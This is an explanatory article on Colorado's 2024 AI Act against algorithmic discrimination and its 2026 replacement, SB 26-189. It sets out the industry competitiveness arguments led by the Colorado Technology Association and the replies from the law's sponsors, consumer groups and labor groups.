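# The Colorado Technology Association's competitiveness argument against the Colorado AI Act, and the critics' replies

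## What the Colorado AI Act required, and what became of it

The Colorado AI Act, formally Senate Bill 24-205, was the first broad state law in the United States against discrimination by artificial intelligence in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. Two years later, before the state had enforced any part of the law, Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, whose duties begin on January 1, 2027. Much of the fight in between was about Colorado's economy. The Colorado Technology Association, the state's technology trade group, and its allies made the competitiveness argument that a state that regulates AI alone loses companies, investment and jobs to other states. The law's sponsors, along with consumer, civil-rights and labor groups, replied that industry was stalling protections people needed.

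The Colorado Technology Association lobbies the state legislature for its members, which range from startups to large technology employers. Brittany Morris Saunders was its president and chief executive when the dispute began. The national Consumer Technology Association, which also lobbied on the law, is a separate group with the same initials. The Colorado association's main allies were the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a statewide group for businesses of all kinds, and TechNet, a national association of technology executives. Founders and investors also wrote their own letters.

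The law's leading sponsors were three Democrats, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez and Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel. *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a press release on Rutinel's campaign site, Manny for Colorado, described it as "the most far-reaching AI legislation in the country."

### A hiring decision under the 2024 law

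Suppose a Denver employer with 200 staff buys software that scores résumés, and a recruiter interviews only the twenty highest-scoring applicants. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), that software is a high-risk AI system because it is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects a Colorado resident's access to, or terms of, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, education, legal services or essential government services. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in the decision and could alter the outcome. A score that keeps someone off the interview list does both, even though a recruiter is involved.

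The vendor here is the developer and the employer is the deployer. Each had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race, sex or disability. Because the definition covered only unlawful treatment or impact, the act on its face did not change what counted as illegal, but it required companies to look for risks of discrimination in advance.

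The vendor's share was mostly paperwork. It had to give the employer:

- a statement of the software's foreseeable uses and its known harmful ones;
- a high-level summary of the training data and the software's known limitations;
- an account of how the vendor had tested for performance and for discrimination;
- instructions for using and monitoring the software, plus whatever the employer needed, so far as feasible, for its own impact assessment.

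The vendor also had to summarize, on its website or in a public inventory, the types of high-risk systems it sold and how it managed the risk of discrimination. It did not have to disclose trade secrets.

The employer had more to do. It needed a risk management program, with a regularly reviewed policy setting out the people and procedures that would catch discrimination. The program would be measured against recognized standards, such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with allowance for the company's size. The employer also needed a written impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, outputs, performance, discrimination risks and monitoring. It had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the system. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment done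 for another law would count if it was similar enough.

The employer also had to tell each applicant, before the decision, that it was using the software, and describe the software and the decision in plain language. If it rejected an applicant, it had to give the main reasons, explain how and how much the software had contributed, and disclose the type and source of the data. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, to a human where technically feasible.

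Most of these documents would have reached the state only if the attorney general asked for them. But an employer that discovered its system had caused discrimination would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general. A vendor would have had 90 days from its own discovery, or from a customer's credible report of discrimination, to notify the attorney general and its other known customers.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A rejected applicant could not sue under it but could still bring any claim available under older discrimination law. If the attorney general sued, a company that had complied with the act's requirements and the attorney general's rules was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise. A company also had a defense if it found and fixed a violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise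 followed a recognized risk framework. The act gave companies no right to cure, which is a period after an official warning to fix a problem before any penalty.

### Whom the small-company exemption covered

The later argument centered on startups, and the Act exempted some small firms from part of its requirements. The exemption applied to deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees that used the system as the developer intended and did not train it on their own data. If the system kept learning, it had to do so from data from other sources. If the developer had supplied a suitable impact assessment, the firm had to make it available to consumers. A firm that met these conditions did not need a risk program, its own impact assessment or the website statement. It still had to use reasonable care, provide the notices, explanation and appeal, and report to the attorney general.

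Developers had no exemption at any size. A twelve-person Boulder startup that used another company's software to screen its own job applicants would have been exempt from the heaviest duties, but if it had built and sold that software, it would have had all of the developer duties. The startups are right on this point, because the exemption does nothing for a company whose product is AI for hiring, lending or housing. But many AI startups don't make such products, and a company whose systems played no part in consequential decisions had little to do under the act beyond telling people when they were dealing with an AI.

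The duties applied to companies doing business in Colorado whose systems helped make decisions about Colorado residents, wherever those companies had their headquarters. A vendor in Austin selling to the Denver employer had to assemble the same documentation as a vendor in Boulder. A Boulder vendor that moved to Austin would still have had the same duties unless it also gave up its Colorado customers.

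### From signing to replacement

Polis had doubts from the start. Forman, Glasser and Shah (2024), in *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, reported that the governor signed with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the law. The main dates after that, most of them in Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), run as follows:

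- **August 2025:** With attempts to amend the law going nowhere, a special session moves its start from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026.
- **December 2025:** A presidential executive order criticizes state laws on algorithmic discrimination.
- **March 17, 2026:** A work group that Polis had convened publishes a framework for a narrower law.
- **April 9, 2026:** xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sues to block the 2024 law.
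- **April 24, 2026:** The US Justice Department enters the case against the law.
- **April 27, 2026:** A federal magistrate judge suspends enforcement.
- **May 14, 2026:** Polis signs SB 26-189, thirteen days after its introduction.

The Colorado Attorney General's Office's *ADMT Chatbot Pre Rulemaking Considerations Document* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) both date the signing of SB 26-189 to May 14, though some accounts put it later in the month. Rodriguez again led the sponsors, this time with Senate President James Coleman and, in the House, Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Titone and Rutinel were also sponsors.

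Most of SB 26-189, including the repeal, takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months after the old law's start date of June 30, 2026. In August 2026 the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) was still citing a rulemaking power "as enacted by SB24-205." Lawyers could argue over whether the 2024 duties formally bound anyone during those six months, but it made little practical difference because the state had already agreed not to enforce them.

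### What SB 26-189 kept and dropped

The Denver employer's résumé software is still covered in 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Ranking is one of the statute's examples.

Employers must still notify applicants beforehand, but a prominent link near the application form is now enough. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in it and explain the applicant's rights. It must also offer a simple way to request more information, such as the software's name and maker and the kinds of personal data behind the result. The applicant can correct factual errors and request human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority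 to override the decision, and may not simply default to the software's output.

Two changes of wording make these rights weaker than they look. The 2024 law required employers to give the principal reasons for a rejection, whereas the new one requires a description of the decision and of the software's part in it. Employers must now provide human review "to the extent commercially reasonable," where the old test was technical feasibility, so expense alone has gone from a weak excuse for not providing it to a much stronger one.

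Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk programs and the impact assessments among the requirements that the new law omits. The new law also drops the annual reviews, the public website statements and the duty to report discovered discrimination to the attorney general. It no longer exempts small deployers, but that exemption had excused them only from requirements that no longer exist. Developers still have no exemption by size, though they now have to provide less information: intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions, and notice of material updates.

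SB 26-189 relies on existing discrimination law instead of the duty of care. If the résumé software contributes to illegal discrimination, the employer and the vendor are each liable for their share of the fault, and the vendor only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, which could be a valuable protection for a small vendor with a large customer.

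The attorney general remains the only enforcer. Companies gain 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This right to cure expires in 2030. Arnold & Porter put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one employee's time.

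The new law is broader than the 2024 law in some respects. Arnold & Porter point out that "automated decision-making technology" covers more software than "artificial intelligence system" did, because it includes conventional scoring tools and rule-based programs. The new law also protects anyone being evaluated for an opportunity in Colorado, wherever that person lives. An employer whose simple scoring formula fell outside the 2024 law may have to post notices under the new one.

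### The lawsuit and the rules

xAI did not rest its case on competitiveness. Its complaint makes six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, chiefly about free speech and equal protection. The company argues that building a model is an expressive act, and that the 2024 law would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems," in words that Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes from the complaint.

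No court has ruled on whether the 2024 law was constitutional. On April 24 xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked for a pause. StateScoop (2026) quoted their motion, in which Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the 2024 law or a replacement until the rulemaking was over. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed three days later. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order bars the state from investigating or penalizing alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after a decision on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The suspension reflected the likelihood that the law would be replaced.

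xAI's lawsuit remained pending after Colorado replaced the 2024 law. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes the terms, under which xAI will file its injunction request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the 2024 law or for any legislation that replaces it. Those rules were still in draft in late October 2026, so the 28-day period had not begun. The new statute drops the duty of reasonable care, xAI's main target, so the company would need a different argument against the remaining provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine nonetheless thinks the suit could delay the January start.

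Federal pressure has also continued. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement against state rules that, in its view, push developers to distort their models' output. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that Colorado's already repealed law was at the center of the proposal. Arnold & Porter quote the agency's view that Colorado's replacement law "poses many of the same concerns" and that federal consumer-protection law may override it. A proposed statement cannot strike down a state law, but it gives companies a reason to hesitate before spending on compliance.

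The attorney general has to finish the rules by January 1. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a first draft on August 11, issued an interim draft on October 6 and took comments until a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the national business federation, for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect. The attorney general's office had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations," and Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. The privacy group EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. As of November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave January 1,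 2027 as the date the new law takes effect.

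## Why industry said the law would drive startups and investment away

Trade groups asked Polis to veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote on May 7 that nobody had first analyzed where existing law fell short. Three days later the Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, objected to the bill's "extensive disclosure requirements." After Polis signed the bill, sixteen organizations made a fuller case on May 24 in the *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024). The signers included TechNet and groups representing hospitals, lenders and app makers. Neither the Colorado Technology Association nor the Colorado Chamber of Commerce is on the printed list of signers. The association made its own case most clearly in the amendments it proposed that December and in what Morris Saunders said during 2025.

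In June 2024 about 200 executives and investors wrote to Polis of their "collective concern," according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* (2024). The Colorado Sun reported that the signers included Dan Caruso, the founding chief executive of the telecom company Zayo; Bryan Leach, who runs the consumer app company Ibotta; Kent Thiry, former chief executive of DaVita; and the venture capitalist Brad Feld. Another signer, David Cohen, had founded the startup program Techstars with Feld and Polis. Caruso said he learned of the bill only after it became law, when confused investors and companies contacted him. Some in the industry disagreed. Beth Rudden, chief executive of the startup Bast AI, called the bill a "pragmatic and necessary measure," The Gazette reported.

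The strongest version of the competitiveness argument is as follows. The law's definitions cover a lot of ordinary software, so many companies must either comply or pay a lawyer to find out whether they have to. The paperwork costs roughly the same for a product with ten customers as for one with ten thousand, so it burdens startups most. Investors can't tell what the attorney general's rules will require, and they can avoid that uncertainty by backing a company in another state, since no other state has such a law. Because discrimination is already illegal, the law brings Colorado little benefit to make up for the companies it loses.

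### How much software the law covered

The Chamber of Progress told the state's AI task force that AI was difficult, if not impossible, to define without regulating all consumer software. It thought lawmakers had conceded as much by writing a long list of exceptions into the law.

Caruso told the Sun that a grocery store using AI at the register to scan and add up merchandise could face new reporting requirements, even if it had nothing to do with the AI inside. This is wrong under the text of the act, because a register that adds up a grocery bill plays no part in a consequential decision about the shopper and so was not a high-risk system. At most, the store might have had to tell shoppers that they were dealing with an AI. The store's hiring would have been a better example. A chain that bought software to screen job applicants would have needed a risk program and yearly assessments, even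 though it had never seen how the software worked.

Brown (2025), writing on behalf of the Colorado Business Roundtable, a group of large employers, made a similar mistake in *Bad policy threatens Colorado's tech advantage*. Brown's examples of the AI at stake included tools that write school quizzes, manage grocery inventory, take doctors' notes and protect payments at Broncos games. None of these would normally make a consequential decision.

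The statute also excluded a list of everyday technologies, which BSA (2024), a software trade group, reproduced in its markup of the act. The list includes calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters. It gave companies less protection than it seems to, because a listed product lost its exclusion if it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and a product that never did so was outside the definition anyway. Coverage therefore depended on how broadly "substantial factor" was interpreted. A general-purpose writing assistant might qualify once a recruiter used it to summarize cover letters, and the company selling it could not easily rule that out. This example supports the complaint about breadth much better than the grocery register does.

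### Small firms and their investors

If the documents for one hiring product cost, hypothetically, $50,000 a year, they would take 10% of revenue at a startup earning $500,000 and 0.01% at a company earning $500 million. A fixed cost does weigh more on a small company, but how much that matters depends on the real cost, and the sixteen groups gave no figure in May 2024. Business was still asking the state for one in October 2026, when Crenshaw urged the attorney general to publish an estimate of companies' costs under the replacement law's rules.

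Eli Wood, the founder of a small software company, Black Flag Design, feared that the state would penalize small firms for bias that came with the AI systems they built on, Colorado Politics reported. His company relied heavily on open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and which large corporations often help develop. Inherited bias alone would not have broken the law, because the duty was to use reasonable care. But a startup selling a hiring tool would still have had to look for the bias, and the maker of the underlying general-purpose model might not have had to give the startup any of the documents that the startup had to give its own customers. This was a real problem, at least for companies that built products for consequential decisions.

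Investors' main objection was uncertainty. The sixteen groups complained that the attorney general's broad power to write rules made it worse, since anyone funding a startup in June 2024 had to guess what those rules would be. The Sun also described confusion over whether a local company using ChatGPT would have to reassess its compliance whenever OpenAI changed the model. "You cut off a bunch of investment into Colorado," Caruso said of the law, without naming a deal that had fallen through. Brown offered even weaker evidence, that executives from other states' business roundtables had shown "keen interest" in what Colorado would do when they met in Denver in the fall of 2024. They may have been worried or just curious about the first law of its kind.

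### One state on its own

Colorado had planned to act alongside Connecticut, where Rodriguez had worked with a state senator on a similar bill. The sixteen groups described how the two bills moved in step to spare companies a patchwork of different state laws. Colorado lobbyists watched Connecticut's amendments to see what would reach Denver a week or two later. But Connecticut's legislature adjourned on May 8 without passing its bill. The groups quoted Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to Polis: "you shouldn't have one state doing it." They wrote that the bill's failure left Colorado at "a unique disadvantage." In October 2024, TechNet (2024) added that a California bill, which it described as a narrower version of Colorado's, had also failed to pass.

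Whether a state loses companies by being the only one with such a law depends on whether they can escape the law by leaving. In TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), a coalition of free-market think tanks, trade groups and a few business owners warned that Colorado companies would lose ground to firms in states with lighter rules. The coalition also warned that businesses outside Colorado would face pressure to comply. The second warning weakens the first, because the law would still have applied to an AI vendor that left the state but kept its Colorado customers.

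The argument is stronger for employers than for AI vendors. The act protected Colorado residents, so a company deciding where to put 500 new jobs could have avoided most of the hiring rules by putting the jobs in Utah. A startup's first customers are often nearby, so it might also prefer a state where they had no forms to fill in. An investor who believes Colorado is hostile may stay away even if that belief is mistaken.

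### Whether existing law was enough

The sixteen groups wrote that employment, anti-discrimination and defamation laws already gave Coloradans "robust protections" whatever technology a company used. Doug Johnson of the national Consumer Technology Association made a similar argument in June 2024 and added that federal agencies had affirmed that their powers applied to automated systems. His association wanted Colorado to repeal the act.

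This claim is important to the argument because if the law prevents no harm, even a modest cost is too much. The claim is correct about what is illegal. An employer that discriminates against older applicants breaks the law whether a manager or a program rejects them. But the 2024 act was mostly about finding discrimination, and an applicant who doesn't know that software scored her résumé is unlikely to sue over the score. The groups' letter did not address that problem.

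### The June promise and the December proposals

Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez answered the executives on June 13, 2024, with a public letter promising to revise the law. They wrote that "home grown businesses" had warned of prohibitive costs, job losses and "a diminished capacity to raise capital." They repeated these fears without offering findings of their own, but Rodriguez was the law's lead author. They planned to confine the law to the riskiest systems, have the attorney general investigate after the fact instead of requiring disclosures in advance, and let consumers appeal only to the attorney general. They also wanted to regulate developers more than the small companies that used other firms' software. That last change would have helped a shop that bought an AI product, but not the AI startups the executives said they were worried about, because those startups are developers.

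Industry groups turned the promise into proposed statutory language. Champoux (2024) presented the changes to the state's AI task force on December 20 on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The presentation, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, listed the June letter as its first item. The three groups' 17-page draft, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), contains the full text of the changes.

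The definitions would have been narrower. Algorithmic discrimination would have meant a violation of existing state or federal anti-discrimination law, which was close to the act's existing definition. Employment decisions would have counted only if they significantly affected hiring, promotion, termination or pay, and housing decisions only if they concerned a primary residence. The new exemptions mattered more. One would have covered software that performs "a preparatory task" for an assessment, and the vendor of the Denver employer's résumé software could have argued that scoring only prepares for the recruiter's judgment. Another would have covered creditors subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, exempting most lenders even though the act was partly about lending.

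Under the proposed right to cure, the attorney general would have had to describe an alleged violation and give the company 90 days to fix it before suing. The three groups pointed out that earlier versions of the bill had included such a period, and said the law should not punish companies for technical mistakes made in good faith.

An employer that discovered its software had discriminated would no longer have had to tell the state. The groups wrote that making a company report itself "may be legally problematic." The attorney general would have needed reasonable cause to believe a company had broken the law before demanding documents, although those documents might be the best evidence of a violation.

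TechNet had already called the consumer's right to appeal "untenable" in its current form. The draft would have replaced that right with reports to the attorney general, who would use them to spot trends and choose investigations. A rejected job applicant could have reported her concerns, but the employer would not have had to look at her application again.

**A 2027 start.** The law would have taken effect on February 1, 2027, a year later than planned.

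The draft would also have made compliance with the act's requirements conclusive proof of reasonable care, whereas the 2024 law let the state argue otherwise. It had no broader exemption for small companies, though Champoux listed "small business exceptions" among the items still under review. That omission is strange, since so much of the public argument was about startups. Lighter paperwork would have helped small vendors, but most of these changes would have helped a bank or a large software company at least as much. SB 26-189 eventually included a right to cure and a 2027 start, and it imposed no duty to self-report, but it kept the applicant's right to human review.

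### Weiser's testimony and the calls for delay

The most important convert to this argument was Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law. In May 2025 the Senate was considering SB 25-318, Rodriguez's bill to amend the act. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) told senators that the bill did not fix the act's problems and that going ahead too quickly could put Colorado "at a competitive disadvantage in an emerging field." He said they should delay the act by a year if they could not improve the bill in time.

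Like the trade groups, Weiser said that AI was hard to separate from other software, that impact assessments could be costly, and that many organizations using AI were unprepared for them. He suggested that these organizations might only have to disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions, leaving any assessments to developers. Unlike the December draft, the testimony included a specific exemption for startups, covering companies no more than five years old with up to $10 million in capital raised and $5 million in revenue. Weiser also had an objection of his own, that policing every company that used AI would be "a massive enforcement challenge" for the attorney general's office.

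This is better evidence that the law was hard to administer than that it was driving companies away. Weiser offered no count of lost firms or investment. Weiser still thought states should regulate AI, and that year led a bipartisan group of state attorneys general in opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. On the day of the testimony, Weiser joined Polis and Denver Mayor Mike Johnston in asking for a delay to January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025).

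SB 25-318 failed, and the Colorado Technology Association kept pressing for more time. Richard reported in *Tech industry outcry stalls Colorado's AI law as Congress weighs ban* that Morris Saunders said the association wanted to push the start to "at least 2027" because of its "serious concerns with the law." The same report quoted Kelly Kinnebrew, a Boulder founder who had testified against the 2024 bill but liked SB 25-318 because it had clearer exemptions for a startup of her size. "It won't impact us for a good while," Kinnebrew said. A good small-company exemption would therefore have solved much of the problem for at least one founder. After the bill failed, Kinnebrew signed the coalition letter that TechFreedom published in August, which asked for a delay until August 2027.

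The legislature settled on June 30, 2026, as the law's new effective date. Morris Saunders welcomed the extra months as a chance to "safeguard jobs, and preserve Colorado's competitiveness," in a statement quoted in Colorado Politics' *Tech group lauds move to delay new AI regulation* (2025). In September, the association and the Colorado Chamber argued in a joint article, Colorado Politics' *From pause to possibility* (2025), that poorly designed or rushed rules "discourage investment and leave responsible employers exposed." But they wanted to build on the existing work "rather than starting over." Caruso wanted the legislature to repeal the law and start again, so the business side was not united on what should replace it.

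### The open letter of April 2026

In January 2026 Complete Colorado (2026), a news site run by the free-market Independence Institute, quoted a letter in which city leaders also warned that the law risked "driving jobs out of Colorado." The biggest public appeal came in April with *Ensuring Colorado's Innovation Future*, an open letter that Caruso organized. The Gazette's *State business leaders, Polis send warning as companies leave* reported 233 signers, including Polis and Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber.

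The signers wrote that investors and executives increasingly saw Colorado as "less predictable and less competitive," and that founders and investors "are mobile; they can build and scale elsewhere." They cited the software company Palantir's decision to move its headquarters out of the state. But they blamed "political rhetoric and policies" in general and never mentioned the AI law. Their nine requests included a 20-year technology strategy, faster permitting and more housing. They also asked the state to assess why companies were choosing other places, which suggests they had not settled on one cause.

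Caruso was more specific in an interview with The Gazette, calling the AI law "the most glaring" of several recent policies that had sent companies the wrong message. "It's silly to single ourselves out," Caruso said. Governor Polis, appearing beside Caruso on television, said businesses were worried about not knowing what would come next from the legislature or ballot measures, rather than about one bill. The letter is evidence that many business leaders were unhappy with Colorado, but it doesn't show that the 233 signers blamed the AI law, because the text they signed didn't mention it.

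Polis kept making the argument after signing the replacement. The following week, he told business leaders that it was hard for "a small to mid-sized state like Colorado" to regulate in a way that "cuts us off from opportunity" (Wilson, *Gov. Polis tells Colorado lawmakers to go easy on tech regulations*, 2026). In October 2026, a new group, Founded Colorado, began working to give the state's companies a say in proposed laws and the rules that implement them (MATR, *Today a group of us launched Founded Colorado*, 2026).

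## How sponsors and advocates replied, and whether industry was stalling

Business groups argued mostly about what the law would cost companies. Its defenders answered that companies were already using biased software on Coloradans, who had no way to find out. "Do you even know that this AI system is being used?" Titone asked in the interview that Richard reported. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO labor federation, told senators in May 2025 that people didn't know because "the companies will not tell us," according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

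In *A Call to Strengthen Colorado's AI Leadership in the Special Session* (2025), a letter to Polis, Vinhcent Le of the advocacy group TechEquity Action wrote that hiring tools could reject qualified people because of race, sex or age, that rental-screening software discriminated against Black and Hispanic tenants, and that insurers' algorithms denied claims no human had meaningfully examined. The letter linked to research on bias in résumé screening and to two settled lawsuits, one over a tutoring company's hiring software and the other against SafeRent, which scores rental applicants.

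Le wrote that such systems were already in use across Colorado but didn't name one. If the advocates are right that people can't see the software, few Colorado cases would become public. But that also means nobody knows how common the problem is in the state.

Rodriguez told a 2024 hearing that companies had to give notice, assess risks and produce "an accountability report when something goes wrong," The Colorado Sun reported. That summary leaves out much of the work the act requires, including the risk management program and the appeals.

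Defenders also disputed the economic argument. Le argued that testing for bias makes better products, which attract customers and investment. Beth Rudden, who works in the industry at Bast AI, argued that the bill would build trust in AI and hold developers accountable for unethical conduct, according to The Gazette's *Organizations urge Colorado governor to veto AI bill*. Neither offered data, so their arguments are no better supported than Caruso's warning about lost investment.

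### What labor and consumer groups wanted

In June 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to revise the act before the task force, which included labor and consumer groups, had met. Matt Scherer, a lawyer at the civil-liberties nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, told The Colorado Sun that the changes would "completely neuter the law." He said the sponsors had made only modest improvements to "a largely industry-crafted bill."

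The lobbying register partly supports Scherer. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists lobbyists by client, shows that the Colorado AFL-CIO opposed the bill two days after its introduction and dropped its opposition only in May. The Colorado Technology Association registered as seeking amendments, not as an opponent. But the register doesn't show who wrote the text, so it can't confirm Scherer's description of it as "industry-crafted".

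Later in 2024 thirteen labor, consumer and civil-rights groups, including the Consumer Federation of America, the ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports, wrote to policymakers. They wanted to keep the broad definition of covered systems, the notices, the impact assessments, the explanations and human appeals, and the attorney general's power to write rules. They also asked for more:

- a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems;
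- notices that tell people what a system measures and how, and explanations they can act on;
- tests of whether a system actually measures what it is supposed to, and whether it might break labor, consumer or civil-rights law;
- fewer exemptions;
- a right for consumers and local district attorneys to sue.

The groups explained these requests to the state's AI task force in a slide presentation, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. They worried that a duty of "reasonable care" would suggest a laxer standard for software than for people, because discrimination law can hold an employer liable no matter how careful it was. On explanations, they cited Minnesota's privacy law, which entitles people to learn what they could have done to get a different decision.

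They also thought the exemption for companies with fewer than 50 employees was too generous, which put them at odds with the startups. They warned that they would ask for broader definitions if business reopened the existing ones. Each side saw the 2024 text as a compromise that already favored the other, so they were unlikely to agree on changes quickly.

### The fight over "substantial factor"

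The groups objected most strongly to narrowing "substantial factor," the phrase that determined which software the act covered. TechNet's members hoped for a narrower definition, such as one covering only decisions made without human review, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*.

If the law had covered only software that controlled the decision, the Denver employer could have exempted itself by reasoning that its recruiter made the final choice and that the score was one factor among many. It could then have given applicants no notice, even though in practice the recruiter might have interviewed whoever ranked highest. Rejected applicants wouldn't have known about the software, so they wouldn't have complained about it, and the attorney general would have had little reason to investigate.

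The groups' example was New York City's hiring law, which applies only to software that replaces or dominates human judgment. They cited a study by academic and public-interest researchers as showing that companies had "almost totally ignored it." An outsider who finds no notice can't easily tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has decided that it doesn't apply. The groups also blamed weak enforcement, so the law's narrow definition may not be the whole explanation.

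A broad definition may also cover general-purpose tools such as writing assistants. The groups' argument is therefore much stronger for notices, which are cheap, than for yearly impact assessments.

### Why the 2025 amendment bill died

Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318 on April 28, 2025, nine days before the Colorado General Assembly's session ended. The bill, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have removed companies' duties to use reasonable care and to report risks of discrimination to the attorney general. It would also have exempted developers from some disclosures if they met roughly the same age and size limits as in Weiser's proposed startup exemption and their systems made a limited number of decisions. Enforcement would have started in January 2027.

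Job applicants would also have lost the right to appeal a "competitive decision," such as a rejection for a job that someone else had already filled. In return, companies would have had to tell people more about decisions, and impact assessments would have had to cover accessibility, privacy and labor law.

Business groups still had many objections, including several specific ones that amendments could have fixed. Ruthie Barko of TechNet said "substantial factor" remained too vague and objected that companies would get only seven days to cure a violation, The Sum & Substance reported. Industry had asked for 90 days in its December 2024 draft. Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association warned that banks might have to notify customers whenever they blocked a suspicious card payment, because the exemption for anti-fraud software didn't apply if the software denied someone a good or service.

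TechNet and the bankers asked for amendments at the May 5 hearing. The Colorado Technology Association opposed the bill outright, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). When Rodriguez asked whether the bill was at least an improvement, Morris Saunders replied that the association's board would have sought amendments if it "believed that it was better," The Colorado Sun reported. This is strong evidence for the stalling charge, because the bill removed two of the act's main duties and exempted some startups, yet the association preferred to keep the old law and ask for more time.

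Forseth told senators that labor had given industry "90% of what they wanted." Nobody can check that percentage, but Rodriguez acknowledged that "both sides were not happy with the bill." The AFL-CIO itself was neutral on it, and lawyers who represent employees registered against it.

Senator Rodriguez had planned to replace the whole bill with a short delay, to April 2026. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, proposed January 2027 instead, but the committee voted down that date 4–3, with Rodriguez in the majority. The committee then killed the bill at Rodriguez's request. Titone stopped a last attempt at delay with a filibuster, according to Simon in *Colorado's AI Act*.

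### How the August 2025 deal broke down

Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that August, which he had called mainly to close a budget gap. Rodriguez thought the session was too short to deal with the law and suspected that opponents wanted "to kill my policy," according to Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025).

Rodriguez and Titone proposed SB 4, which would have replaced the 2024 act with a simpler disclosure law. The shopping-app company Ibotta and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition backed a rival bill, House Bill 1008. It would have relied on existing civil-rights and consumer law, enforced by the attorney general, and given individuals less scope to sue, according to Axios' *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session* (2025). Its sponsors soon reduced it to a delay of the 2024 act.

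SB 4 started with a lot of support. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 26 witnesses for the bill and three against it at the August 21 hearing. Supporters included AARP, disability groups and unions. The Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Chamber, TechNet and school officials asked for amendments, as did the state's information-technology and economic-development offices.

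By Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez thought business, labor, educators and consumer groups had a deal. It would have simplified the disclosures further and let people correct information about themselves. According to Simon, Rodriguez had also dropped a requirement that companies list the twenty personal characteristics that most influenced a decision.

The deal failed over joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. If a case over the Denver employer's software had ended in a $100,000 award, the software vendor might have had to pay all of it and then try to recover the employer's share. If the employer had gone bankrupt, the vendor would have had to bear that share itself. An earlier version of SB 4 included safe harbors, conditions under which a company would escape this liability, but Rodriguez removed them.

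Simon places joint liability in the bill's early text, whereas The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* attributes it to an amendment late on Sunday. Either way, vendors faced a bigger legal risk on Monday than they had the week before.

In the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation*, Furman said the Chamber and the Colorado Technology Association had "worked in good faith," but other groups wanted a liability system that no other state had. Furman said that system would have raised legal risks "for all businesses" and hurt Colorado's competitiveness.

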